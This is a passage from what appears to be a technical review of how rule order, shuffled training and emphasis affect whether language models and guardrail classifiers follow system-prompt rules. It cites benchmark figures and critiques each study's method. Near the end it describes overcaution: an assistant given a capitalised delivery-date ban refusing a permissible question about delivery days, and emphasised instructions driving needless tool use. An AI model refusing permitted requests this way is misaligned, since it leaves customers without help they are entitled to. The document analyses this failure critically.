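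$$\text{saving} = \frac{(k-1) \times \text{tokens before the shuffled part}}{k \times \text{all tokens}}$$

Suppose the shop's prompt has a 60-token introduction, 60 tokens of rules and a 3,000-token delivery policy. With three rule orders, caching saves 65% of the tokens if the rules come after the policy, but only about 1% if they come before it. Moving the rules after the policy would save money but could change how often the model follows them. Alternatively, the developer could rotate among a few fixed rule orders and keep a cached copy of the prompt for each.

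Finally, shuffling makes failures harder to reproduce. Five rules can be ordered in 120 ways, and a fault that appears only when the delivery-date rule is third will affect about one call in five. A developer who investigates a complaint by rerunning the conversation with a new order will usually miss the fault. Developers therefore need to log the order used for each call, and to test a reworded rule in several orders before attributing a change in compliance to the new wording.

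## Does training on shuffled rules make a model indifferent to order?

Models trained on lists in random order change fewer of their answers when the order changes, but they still change some. The best-controlled comparison tested answer options rather than rules. Most of the improvement came from training on the task itself, and a smaller part came from shuffling. Developers of several guardrail models also varied the rule lists in training, but they changed other things at the same time, so their results don't show how much shuffling helped.

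### Why shuffling should help

Suppose the furniture shop trains a guardrail model on thousands of replies, each labeled as breaking a rule or not. If the ban on promising a delivery date is fourth in every training prompt, the model can learn to associate promises with the fourth slot instead of using the rule's text. It may then miss a promise when the shop moves the ban to the top. If the shop shuffles the rules for each example and keeps the reply's label the same, the rule in the fourth slot varies, and position no longer predicts the right answer.

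Shuffling removes two patterns: violations may involve one slot more often than the others, and each rule may always occupy the same slot. If the shop instead collected the same number of violations of every rule, it would remove only the first pattern.

Training commonly penalises a model by $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability that it gives to the correct label. Averaged over rule orders π, the penalty obeys

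$$\text{average}_{\pi}(-\ln p_{\pi}) \;\ge\; -\ln\big(\text{average}_{\pi}\, p_{\pi}\big)$$

The two sides are equal only if *p* is the same in every order. For a given average probability, a model therefore does best when order doesn't affect *p*.

But this pressure is weak when the model is unsure. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 0.55 in one order and 0.45 in another, so that its verdict depends on the order. Giving 0.50 in both orders would lower the average penalty only from 0.698 to 0.693, while giving 0.60 in both would lower it to 0.511. Training on shuffled lists rewards correct verdicts much more than consistent ones, so the model could remain sensitive to order in doubtful cases long after it has become consistent in clear ones.

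### Reordering the rules of a guardrail model

Guardrail models are a convenient test case because researchers can compare a safe/unsafe verdict across orders. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, did this with 2,000 examples from GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which a single rule decides whether each text is safe. They presented the rules in their original order, in reverse and at random, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same (all figures in per cent):

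| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed orders | Verdict consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3 | 77.7 | 89.1 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7 | 67.1 | 65.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7 | 74.2 | 86.7 |

DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail model trained to apply whatever rules the prompt contains, lost 7.4 points. It changed its verdict on 13.3% of the examples. At least three-quarters of those changes must have been from right to wrong to produce a net loss that large.

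Qwen3-4B with reasoning lost no accuracy but still changed 10.9% of its verdicts. GuardReasoner-3B was more accurate in the changed orders, yet it was the least consistent model. It also reasons before giving a verdict, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee consistency. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's consistency by almost ten points, but it also increased the average time per verdict from 0.25 to 9.7 seconds.

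Li and colleagues cite the high standard deviations of the consistency scores, from 31 to 47 points, as evidence that many verdicts change arbitrarily. These figures add nothing to the averages. Each example scores 1 if the verdict stays the same and 0 if it changes, and the standard deviation of such scores depends only on their average *p*. For Qwen3-4B:

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \sqrt{0.796 \times 0.204} \approx 0.403$$

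That is the published value, and the other three models' values can be calculated from their averages in the same way. The averages are fairly precise, with margins of error of about two points or less.

The test also has no baseline for how often verdicts change when the rules stay in the same order. The models ran at temperature zero, but the smaller DynaGuard-4B has random sampling built into it. If DynaGuard-8B does too, some of its verdicts may have changed because of sampling rather than order.

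### Deleting the broken rule

A guardrail model that ignored its rules and approved every text would never change its verdicts, so Li and colleagues also tested whether verdicts depend on the relevant rule. They took texts that broke a rule and deleted only the rules each text broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. In the shop's case, "it should be with you by Friday" would become acceptable once the delivery-date ban was deleted.

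The verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for its reasoning version and 36% for DynaGuard-8B. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that guardrail models rely on position and on general ideas of harm instead of the supplied rules. But when they deleted the whole list in the same test, all three models judged nearly everything safe. If DynaGuard-8B judged texts by a general idea of harm, it should still have flagged many of them. When some rules remained, it may instead have matched the text to one of them, or been more likely to flag text because the prompt contained rules.

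The three percentages probably also describe different texts. Li and colleagues report accuracy and F1, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. These two scores imply that Qwen3-4B correctly flagged a violation in only about 7% of all examples, compared with 21% for its reasoning version and 18% for DynaGuard-8B. Because Qwen3-4B caught so few violations, its 64% is presumably a share of those it caught. If those were mostly obvious violations, where the text closely matches the wording of a rule, deleting that rule would be especially likely to change the verdict.

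Li and colleagues conclude that training on rule lists eroded DynaGuard-8B's ability to reason about rules. Showing this would require comparing DynaGuard-8B with the model it was trained from, but they compare it with Qwen3-4B, which is half its size. The shuffling results also suggest the opposite, since DynaGuard-8B was more consistent than Qwen3-4B without reasoning, and slightly more accurate even after reordering.

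### A guardrail model trained on varied lists

Li and colleagues built a guardrail model, LPG-4B, to avoid these weaknesses. It replaces most written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text, then names the broken rules in its verdict. Its training data pairs each of about 40,000 records with a newly drawn list of four to ten rules in random order. Each list includes every rule that the text breaks, and 30% of lists also contain one or two rules from another source.

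They tested LPG-4B on a modified version of DynaBench, a benchmark with about 14 rules per list and up to 91 in the longest. They shuffled half of the lists. In 30% of the unsafe examples they also deleted the broken rules, changed the correct verdict to "safe" and shuffled the rules that were left. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Original DynaBench | Modified DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
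| Qwen3-4B | 56.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 71.8 | 59.5 |
| DynaGuard-8B | – | 71.8 |
| LPG-4B | 73.9 | 72.2 |

LPG-4B's 0.4-point lead over DynaGuard-8B is too small to show that either model is better. Li and colleagues call their ranking stable because repeated runs gave margins of error of at most 1.3 points. But they didn't include DynaGuard-8B in those runs, and the margins reflect only randomness in the models' output, not the choice of test examples.

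DynaGuard-4B lost 12.3 points on the modified benchmark and LPG-4B lost only 1.7, which suggests that training on varied lists helps. But the modified benchmark deletes rules as well as shuffling them, so the scores don't show how much of either loss comes from order. Qwen3-4B gained six points, probably because deleting rules makes more examples safe and this model usually answers "safe".

Li and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one component of a system at a time, but none of them removes shuffling. The closest ablation removes their model's internal reasoning steps, so that it gives its verdict directly, as DynaGuard-4B does. This version scored 68.1% on the modified benchmark, almost nine points more than DynaGuard-4B. Varied lists may explain part of that gap, but the two models also learned from different texts. The researchers don't report verdict consistency for LPG-4B either,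 although they criticise the other models on that measure. A direct test would be to train one model twice on the same records, with and without shuffling, and compare the consistency of the two versions on new lists.

### Shuffling labels and shuffling places

Each rule in a numbered list has a number and a position, and either can change without the other. For example, the delivery-date ban could stay fourth while its number changes from 4 to 2, or move to the top and keep the number 4. Ordinary shuffling followed by renumbering changes both.

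Labels matter most when a guardrail model has to name the category of a violation. Li and colleagues credit the 2023 model Llama Guard with establishing the practice of fine-tuning a language model on a fixed set of safety categories. If a category always has the same number, a model can memorise the number and largely ignore the description. To prevent this, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025, *ProGuard*) randomly reassign the numbers to the descriptions when training a guardrail model for text and images. They don't say whether the order of the descriptions also changes. They also remove some categories at random, so the model has to recognise that a risk is missing from the list and suggest a name for it.

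Using the categories from OpenAI's moderation dataset, ProGuard-7B chose the right category for 77% of unsafe texts, compared with 20% for the original Llama Guard. This suggests that ProGuard-7B adapts better to an unfamiliar list, but it also reasons before answering and has a different base model and training data. Yu and colleagues compared training strategies that differed in learning method but not in shuffling, and none of these results measures sensitivity to order.

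In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) vary the list more widely. They pair the same text with the full set of rules, a subset, a single rule, or merged or reworded rules, and they also vary the numbering and lettering. They argue that this keeps the model from relying on a fixed rule order. But some of these variations are weaker than shuffling because they leave the remaining rules in the same relative order. If the shop drops its first rule, the ban on promising a delivery date moves from fourth to third but still comes after the first-name rule and before the ticket number.

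Their model reached 74.2% accuracy on a test that changes which rules apply but not their order, compared with 64.7% for a general model of similar size. In the reasoning examples used for training, the answer takes its title from the first broken rule. If a text breaks two rules, reordering them could therefore change which one the model names, even when the safe/unsafe verdict stays the same.

Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, measured the effects of labels and places separately for answer options. They had Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B choose from lettered lists, then trained both models on 9,100 questions with a fresh random order for each example. These are the percentages of answers that changed when the researchers moved only the letters, only the places, or both:

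| What moved | Gemma, before training | Gemma, after | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 9.1 | 5.4 | 14.0 | 3.8 |
| Places only | 12.0 | 8.4 | 22.7 | 6.8 |
| Both | 11.9 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

Position mattered more than the letter in both models, before and after training, so renumbering categories without moving them would probably leave much of the order dependence. Changing only the positions hurt performance more than changing both positions and letters, possibly because it puts the letters out of alphabetical order, a format the models rarely see.

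### Training with and without shuffling

The models in Teng and colleagues' study quickly became less sensitive to order, then levelled off. After one epoch (a single pass through the training data), one shuffle changed 7.1% of Gemma's answers and 7.4% of Qwen's. Two more epochs lowered these shares only to 5.6% and 6.0%. The remaining changes were most common on hard questions, such as guessing which of two headlines had drawn more clicks, where swapping the headlines changed 22% of Gemma's answers and 30% of Qwen's.

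Training models on alphabetically sorted options did not make them indifferent to order either. They changed 7.2% and 8.5% of their answers when given options sorted from Z to A instead.

These results show how much position bias remained after shuffled training, but not how much the shuffling reduced it. The models also practiced the kinds of questions in the test, which could have made their answers more consistent across orders. Separating the two effects requires a second model trained on the same questions in a fixed order.

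Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, made that comparison with Laya, a small model that scores each option and picks the highest-scoring one instead of writing text. They trained it on 2,818 examples and tested it on 951 questions, each with 3, 5 or 12 options shown in several orders. The last two columns come from separate 12-option tests. One measures how much accuracy differs between the best and worst positions for the correct option, and the other uses options with identical descriptions.

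| Training | Answers that changed | Average accuracy | Gap between slots | Identical options, most vs least likely slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 69.1% | 10.1 points | 4.9 times |
| Fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 4.5 points | 1.4 times |
| Shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% | 1.4 points | 2.2 times |
| Shuffled, options isolated | 0.5% | 86.0% | 0.0 points | 1.2 times |

Training in a fixed order lowered the share of changed answers by 14.4 points, and shuffling lowered it by another 4.2. Khan and L give a range of 2.2 to 6.4 points for the second figure, but that range accounts only for the choice of test questions. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point also changes the result. The share averaged 8.5% over four shuffled runs and 11.3% over three fixed-order runs, but one fixed-order run, at 8.6%, did better than two of the shuffled ones. The benefit of shuffling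 may therefore be closer to three points, though seven runs are too few to be sure.

Shuffling might help more with ordinary training data. Khan and L put the correct answer in every slot equally often, so even the fixed-order model would not have scored higher by choosing one slot more often. A developer's own examples may be less balanced.

On the 12-option questions, shuffled training nearly eliminated the average advantage of any slot, and the remaining gap of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. But 10.7% of answers changed in at least one of 24 orders, compared with 13.0% after fixed-order training.

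After shuffled training, fewer than 1% of the model's confident answers changed, but 14 of its 19 least confident answers did. This is expected, because training puts only weak pressure on doubtful cases.

When all 12 options had the same description, the model trained on shuffled lists chose less evenly among the slots than the fixed-order model did. This comparison rests on one training run of each kind, so the difference may be due to chance. But shuffled training doesn't train a model to choose evenly when the text gives no basis for choosing, because every training question has a correct answer that depends on what the options say.

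Isolating the options worked much better than shuffling alone. The model in the last row of the table uses a layout much like that of set-based prompting, and no shuffle changed any of its answers. Its average accuracy was 0.9 points below the shuffle-trained model's for Gemma and about equal for Qwen, although it was about four points worse on a task missing from the training data. Teng and colleagues use a similar layout in their model, Prism-1, which scores every option separately.

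### From answer options to rules

The percentages from these two studies don't transfer to guardrail models. Choosing one option means rejecting the others, but a guardrail model should report a violation if a text breaks any rule, so extra attention to the first rule needn't mean less attention to the fifth. The GuardSet-X results show that order still affects verdicts, though the effect may respond differently to training.

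The distinction between average bias and individual changes is more likely to carry over. If the shop trains its guardrail model on shuffled rules and the model then catches violations equally well in every slot, the shop should still check whether individual verdicts change when the rules are reordered. Verdicts on vague promises, such as "it should be with you by Friday", are the most likely to change.

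Isolation suits guardrail models because most rules can be checked one at a time. Bai and colleagues observe that checking each rule separately is more reliable in practice than checking all of them together, but needs one call per rule. They describe an attention mask that isolates the rules from each other while the model checks them all in a single pass. Rules that depend on each other would still have to stay together.

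Isolation also keeps irrelevant additions from changing a model's choice, a problem that shuffling a fixed set of rules doesn't address. When Teng and colleagues added one irrelevant option to each list, the shuffle-trained models switched between the original options in about 3% of cases, while Prism-1 never did. By analogy, adding a rule about exclamation marks could change a guardrail model's verdict on a delivery promise. LPG-4B and SingGuard were trained on lists with different rules, which at least exposes a model to such additions.

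This evidence applies less directly to models that write replies, because the studies of guardrail models and answer options measure a single decision. The shop could train its assistant on shuffled rules paired with replies that follow all of them, but these studies can't show whether it would then follow its fourth rule as often as its first.

When the order of rules sets their priority, shuffling them without correcting the labels teaches a model to ignore that priority. Bai and colleagues edit rules, including their priority, and avoid a similar problem by working out the correct label again for each edited list.

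## Does emphasis make a model follow a rule more often?

No published study seems to test emphasis alone as a remedy for position bias. Related experiments show that capitals, marks and urgent language can improve a model's answers, worsen them or have no effect, depending on the model and the task. Emphasizing some rules may also make a model follow the others less often. OpenAI and Anthropic have advised developers to use forceful wording sparingly with some of their newer models.

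### What emphasis looks like to a model

Emphasis changes the tokens that the model receives, and each kind does so differently:

| Decorator | The furniture shop's rule | Difference in the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Do NOT promise a delivery date. | Different tokens for the same word, sometimes more of them |
| Bold | `**Do not promise a delivery date.**` | Asterisks before and after the rule |
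| Warning word | IMPORTANT: Do not promise a delivery date. | An extra word with its own meaning |
| Symbol | ⚠ Do not promise a delivery date. | Extra tokens that are rare in ordinary prose |
| Urgency or threat | Do not promise a delivery date, or I will lose my job. | An extra claim about the situation |

When a prompt uses asterisks to mark text as bold, the model receives the asterisks. Software displays the text in bold only for human readers.

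Emphasis adds or changes tokens, which can affect a model only because of what it learned in training. Writers tend to capitalise things that matter, so a model trained on their text may treat capitals as a sign of importance. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) proposes this explanation for the effects it reports.

Some forms of emphasis also change a rule's meaning. "Do not promise a delivery DATE" could suggest that promising a delivery week is fine. A threat adds a reason to obey, which the model might weigh against other goals, such as helping the customer. Capitalizing the whole rule or putting it between asterisks is closer to pure emphasis.

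### Why emphasis might offset a bad position

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the shop's five rules have equal attention scores, so each gets 20% of the attention that goes to the list. If capitals raise the score of the delivery-date rule by 1, softmax, the step that turns scores into shares, gives:

$$\text{marked rule: } \frac{e}{e+4} \approx 40\%, \qquad \text{each other rule: } \frac{1}{e+4} \approx 15\%$$

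The advantage shrinks as the developer marks more rules:

| Rules with emphasis | Share of each marked rule | Share of each unmarked rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 12% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 23% | 8% |
| 5 | 20% | – |

By the same arithmetic, emphasis could compensate for position. If placing a rule third lowers its score by 1, its share falls from 20% to about 8%. Capitals that raise the score by 1 would bring the share back to 20%.

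In a real prompt, the model also attends to text outside the list. If the rules and the rest of the prompt each get half of the attention, raising all five rules' scores by 1 increases the list's share to 73%. Emphasizing every rule might therefore shift attention from a long customer message to the list, but it wouldn't favour one rule over another. A model also computes attention many times in every layer, and a larger share of attention doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a rule.

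### What an experiment would have to show

To find out whether emphasis offsets position, an experiment has to vary both together. The researcher puts the same rule in a strong slot and a weak slot, with and without the mark, and measures compliance *C* in each of the four versions. The quantity of interest is the interaction, which shows how much more the mark helps in the weak slot:

$$I = (C_{\text{weak, marked}} - C_{\text{weak, plain}}) - (C_{\text{strong, marked}} - C_{\text{strong, plain}})$$

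A positive interaction doesn't prove that emphasis acts on position specifically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emphasis doubles the odds that the model follows a rule, wherever the rule stands. Compliance would rise from 95% to 97% in the first slot and from 75% to 86% in the third. The gap between the slots would shrink from 20 points to about 12 because the first slot had less room for improvement. That would still be useful to a developer, but emphasis would help just as much with any other rule the model breaks that often, whatever the cause.

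The experiment also has to count how often the model breaks the unmarked rules. In this example, marking the rule in the third slot raises compliance with it by 11 points. If compliance with each of the other four rules fell by three points, replies would break slightly more rules on average. Detecting the eight-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 440 replies for each of the four versions.

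A neutral control would also help. Many forms of emphasis lengthen the prompt, so any benefit could come from the extra tokens instead. Leviathan and colleagues controlled for length in their study of repetition by padding prompts with full stops. A similar control for the shop might replace "IMPORTANT:" with "Note:".

### Marks around a question or a passage

In an older study of reading comprehension, *It Is Not About What You Say*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) did vary order and emphasis together, although they didn't test rules. They gave models a question and a passage containing the answer, and changed which came first. They also used marked prompting, which surrounds part of the prompt with asterisks, quotation marks, or tags containing the word "mark" or "emphasize".

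In the main test of four models, putting the passage first raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 49.9% without emphasis. Adding emphasis raised accuracy from 43.2% to 47.3%, averaged over all kinds of emphasis and both orders. Order had about three times the effect of emphasis. Single asterisks raised the average by only half a percentage point.

The tests with "emphasize" tags on Google search questions show how the two interacted. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the models:

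| Model | Marked text | Question first | Passage first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 46.3 | 58.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | question | 47.6 | 61.3 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | passage | 54.4 | 55.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | none | 28.0 | 51.2 | 23.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | question | 28.4 | 48.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | passage | 42.3 | 50.4 | 8.1 |

Marking the passage removed most of the disadvantage of the worse order, as a remedy for position bias should. When the question came first, marking the passage raised the score of a third model, GPT-J, from 33.3% to 69.0%, which was higher than its score with the passage first and no marks (64.5%).

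But the closing tag may have helped by showing where the passage ends. GPT-2 and GPT-J are trained only to continue text, so when the question comes first and the passage last, they may continue the passage instead of answering. This would explain why marking the passage helped most when it came last. Current chat models already receive a control token at the end of the user's message, so they need a closing tag less.

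The results also varied widely between models and marks. When the question came first, asterisks around the passage lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 31.6%. In an additional test with the passage first, Falcon-7B Instruct's accuracy fell from 39.8% without marks to between 12.6% and 20.8% with marks around the question. The accuracy measure was crude because it relied on an exact string match for the expected answer. It counted 58.1% of Llama 2 7B's answers as correct, whereas a manual check of 100 answers found 82% correct.

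Shaier and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and attention to the marked text. In GPT-2 Large, replacing asterisks around the question with quotation marks raised accuracy from 22.1% to 29.7%, while average attention to the question stayed the same. The softmax illustration may therefore leave out much of how marks affect a model.

### Capitals

Dillitzer and colleagues changed only letter case. They capitalised the correct answer in each prompt, left the rest in lowercase or in its original form, and measured attention and accuracy. The texts came from school science questions, harder multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension.

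In Qwen2.5-7B, capitals in otherwise lowercase text raised the share of attention on the answer by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating capital and lowercase letters, as in "dElIvErY", raised attention more, by up to 2.77 points, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, alternating case lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. Starting each word with a capital had little effect on attention.

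Across the seven language models that answer without reasoning first, ordinary capitals were the only pattern that reliably helped, with average gains of up to 8.95 points. But the researchers had capitalised the correct answer, so on a multiple-choice question a model can score higher by choosing the option that stands out. Capitalising a rule doesn't show a model what to write in this way, so these gains can't predict how much it would increase compliance.

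Some of the extra attention may also come from the way models split words into tokens. Unusual capitals often break a word into more tokens, which together can receive more attention than one. Dillitzer and colleagues reject this explanation because the effect appeared with three families of tokeniser, the software that does the splitting. But all three may split unusually capitalised words into more tokens, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

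Capitalising the entire prompt still raised attention to the answer by 1.16 points. Uniform capitals create no contrast, so the effect isn't as purely relative as in the five-rule illustration. Contrast does seem to affect accuracy, because models did worse when the answer was in lowercase and the rest of the prompt in capitals. Capitalising every rule but one might similarly make a model less likely to follow the remaining rule, but nobody has tested this.

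Capitals typically changed the accuracy of the two reasoning models in the text-only tests by less than half a point. Many newer models reason by default, so capitals may not help them as much as they helped Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.

Less direct evidence supports bold type than capitals. Eliav found no reliable advantage for Markdown over plain text, but the Markdown formatted the whole list, so we can infer little from the result about putting one rule in bold.

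### Urgency

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested urgent language by combining three levels of urgency with three output formats and three personas, such as a developer with 15 years of experience. Testing the effect of position requires the same kind of design. Moderately urgent prompts asked for care and accuracy, while extremely urgent ones described a production outage and threatened job losses. Five OpenAI models attempted 164 programming problems under each of the 27 combinations, and hidden tests checked the code.

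These are the percentages of correct solutions for the four models that don't reason first, averaged over the formats and personas:

| Model | No urgency | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76.6 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 86.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.7 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.1 |

Urgent wording helped both GPT-4o models, though GPT-4o did better with the moderate version than with the threats. The GPT-4.1 models changed by at most 1.4 points. They had less room to improve, and OpenAI had also trained them to follow instructions more closely, which may make extra pressure unnecessary.

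The benefit also depended on the rest of the prompt. Extreme urgency raised GPT-4o mini's score from 73.8% to 82.9% when the prompt had no format or persona. The gain averaged only 3.6 points across all nine combinations of format and persona. A developer who tests a warning in a bare prompt could therefore overestimate how much it will help in a full system prompt.

Jadhav and colleagues predict the score for a prompt that combines format, persona and urgency by adding each factor's separate effect to the bare prompt's score, then compare the prediction with the actual result. When the prompt combined JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency, GPT-4o mini scored 73.2%. This was 12.2 points below the predicted 85.4% and close to the 73.8% it scored with the bare prompt.

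This calculation is very sensitive to errors in the bare prompt's score. All three effects are differences from that score, so the prediction equals the sum of the three single-factor scores minus twice the bare score. If the bare score were three points too low by chance, all eight predictions for a model would be six points too high. The average shortfall for GPT-4o mini was 7.6 points, so a modest error like this could explain much of it. Comparing one rule in two slots, with and without a mark, avoids this problem because all four scores have equal weight.

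This study applied urgency to the whole request and measured whether the code worked, so its results can't show whether a threat attached to one rule makes a model follow that rule at the expense of others.

### Repeated phrases and official labels

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, September 2026) appears to show that cues reduce position bias in Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, but its cues are repeated phrases, not emphasis. The model read two short documents that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had to choose one. A cue was the word "is" directly before the answer, as in "The required system is Agile". The test used 13 pairs of nouns from project management.

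Fitch swapped both the order of the documents and the answers they recommended, which cancelled out the model's preference for particular words. The table gives the strength of the primacy effect in nats, a logarithmic unit. An effect of 0.5 means that moving an answer from the second document to the first multiplies its odds by *e*, or about 2.7.

| Headings and wording | With cues | Without cues |
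|---|---|---|
| Neutral headings, identical wording | 0.485 | 0.884 |
| Neutral headings, different wording | 0.377 | 0.635 |
| Official labels, identical wording | 0.679 | 0.569 |
| Official labels, different wording | 0.172 | 0.482 |
| Official labels and matching text | 0.205 | 0.265 |

Primacy was smaller with cues in four of the five pairs. Fitch had expected cues to increase primacy if a simple copying habit caused the bias, and takes the result as evidence against that explanation. The result isn't evidence that capitals or warning words would help.

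The labels, which presented one document as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update, are a closer parallel to emphasis. In tests without cues, the labels weakened primacy by 0.315 nats when the documents had identical wording and by 0.153 nats when the wording differed, though the smaller reduction could be due to chance. With cues and identical wording, primacy was stronger with labels than without, but that difference could also be due to chance. Fitch's conclusion that the labels consistently reduce the bias therefore holds only for the tests without cues.

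A label such as "Official guideline" makes the text prominent, but it also gives the model a reason to prefer one source. Developers may learn more from how much the results varied between templates. The same model showed a primacy effect five times as strong in one template as in another, although the disagreement between the documents was the same. Emphasis strong enough to offset a bad position in one prompt might therefore be too weak or too strong in another.

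### Telling a model to ignore the order

A developer might also try an instruction such as "Give every rule equal weight, whatever its position". Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tried a similar instruction with models that grade texts. Each model read a list of five scores with descriptions and chose the one that best fitted the text. The researchers rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position, then estimated how much each position changed a score's chance of being chosen.

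Averaged over six models and two collections of texts, changes to the prompt had these effects on the strength of the position preference:

| Change to the prompt | Strength relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Description of the scores in prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Instruction to ignore the order | 0.99 |
| Second look at the model's earlier score | 0.94 |
| Step-by-step check | 0.92 |
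| Two worked reference points | 0.66 |

Telling the model to ignore the order made practically no difference. Two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third. They probably helped because they gave the model more information about what the scores mean, so it relied less on position. Even so, the preference remained statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection.

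For the shop, the equivalent of a reference point would be an example such as "'It should be with you by Friday' counts as a promise." An example adds information instead of emphasis, and might help the model follow the rule in any slot. Nobody has tested whether it narrows the difference between slots.

Xu and colleagues also had models grade several criteria at once, which is closer to following a list of rules than choosing a single score is. The average grade for one criterion shifted by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale, depending on where that criterion appeared. But they tested the changes in the table above only on lists of scores.

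### Raising attention inside the model

A developer who runs an open model can use attention steering to increase attention to a rule without changing its text. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes one such method, InstABoost, as adding a constant to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens before softmax. Adding 1 to one rule's score has the same effect as the capitals in the five-rule illustration.

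An earlier method, PASTA, lowers the weight of everything outside the chosen text. It does so only in some attention heads, the parallel attention calculations that each layer runs. Shaier and colleagues chose the heads by steering each one separately on 500 to 1,000 examples and keeping those that did well on every dataset. They then multiplied the weight of all other text by 0.001. In a steered head, a rule with 20% of the attention would end up with

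$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.001} \approx 99.6\%$$

So the other four rules would almost vanish from that head, although the remaining heads could still use them.

In the reading test, adding "emphasize" tags to the prompt worked about as well for these models as PASTA, which changes the model's computation. Average accuracy was 48.7% with the tags and 49.4% with PASTA. PASTA gave the best result in only 6 of 24 combinations of model, order and dataset. On one set of deliberately difficult questions, with the passage first, it lowered GPT-J's accuracy from 46.2% to 41.7%.

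SpotLight, a newer method, steers only when the instruction has too little attention. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it sets a minimum share and adds whatever is needed to reach it. If the current share is ψ and the minimum is ψ*, softmax implies an addition of

$$\ln \frac{\psi^*(1-\psi)}{\psi(1-\psi^*)}$$

For a rule with 15% of the attention and a minimum of 20%, the increase is about 0.35. A rule that already has 25% gets no increase. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), which introduced the method, reports better instruction-following on four tasks in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with no loss in text quality. It warns that adding a fixed amount can ruin the output when attention is already sufficient.

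Setting a separate minimum level of attention for each rule would be a natural remedy for position bias, since only rules in weak positions would need an increase. It would work only if the model breaks those rules because they get too little attention. The capitals experiment casts some doubt on this, because alternating case received the most attention but still lowered accuracy.

*The Safety Operator* points out that these methods can strengthen an instruction but can't weaken it below its normal level. If a safety rule already makes a model refuse harmless requests, steering attention towards the rule won't help and may make the problem worse. Developers also can't use steering on closed models.

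### When a model follows an emphasised rule too strictly

Advice on forceful wording has changed as models have improved. Amatriain (2024), in *Prompt Design and Engineering*, told readers that "all caps and exclamation marks work!", citing a single example from ChatGPT. Anthropic's guide for Claude Code still recommended "IMPORTANT" and "YOU MUST" to improve compliance with rules.

Other advice from the same companies is more cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* describes that model as following instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors. The Prompt Index's *Mastering GPT-4.1*, a third-party summary of advice for the model, recommends using capitals sparingly because GPT-4.1 might follow them too strictly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends avoiding unnecessary absolute rules and gives ALWAYS, NEVER, "must" and "only" as examples of wording common in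 older prompts. This advice still allows absolute wording for rules that have no exceptions.

*Prompt Engineering Gaps* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These models respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier ones. A line such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." may have kept an older model from underusing a tool, but it can make the newer ones use the tool when it isn't needed. Anthropic's solution was to tone down the language.

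The advice to add "YOU MUST" and the advice to remove it can both be right. Emphasis may help when a model often neglects a rule and do harm when the model already follows it reliably. But compliance tests usually count only the times a model breaks a rule that applies, so they miss the times it applies a rule to a case the rule doesn't cover.

Suppose the shop capitalises its ban on promising a delivery date, and a customer asks which days the van runs in her area. The delivery policy lists those days, and giving them doesn't promise a date, but an assistant that applies the ban too broadly might refuse to answer. That refusal would still count as following all five rules. To catch this, the shop needs to test questions that resemble a request for a promise but have a permissible answer, and compare how often the assistant refuses them with and without the capitals.

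Absolute wording can also leave a model without an acceptable option. The Prompt Index warns that a model told to always call a tool may invent the inputs if the customer hasn't supplied them. It suggests also telling the model to ask for missing information. The shop could likewise write "If the customer asks for a delivery date, give the estimate from the order record and say that it isn't guaranteed." This tells the assistant what to do rather than adding emphasis to the ban, but it also changes what the rule requires.

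Anthropic has since found emphasis of this kind in its own prompts, and concludes in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had been overconstraining Claude Code. Single requests contained both "DO NOT add comments" and an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder.

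## When instructions conflict, does position, emphasis or source decide?

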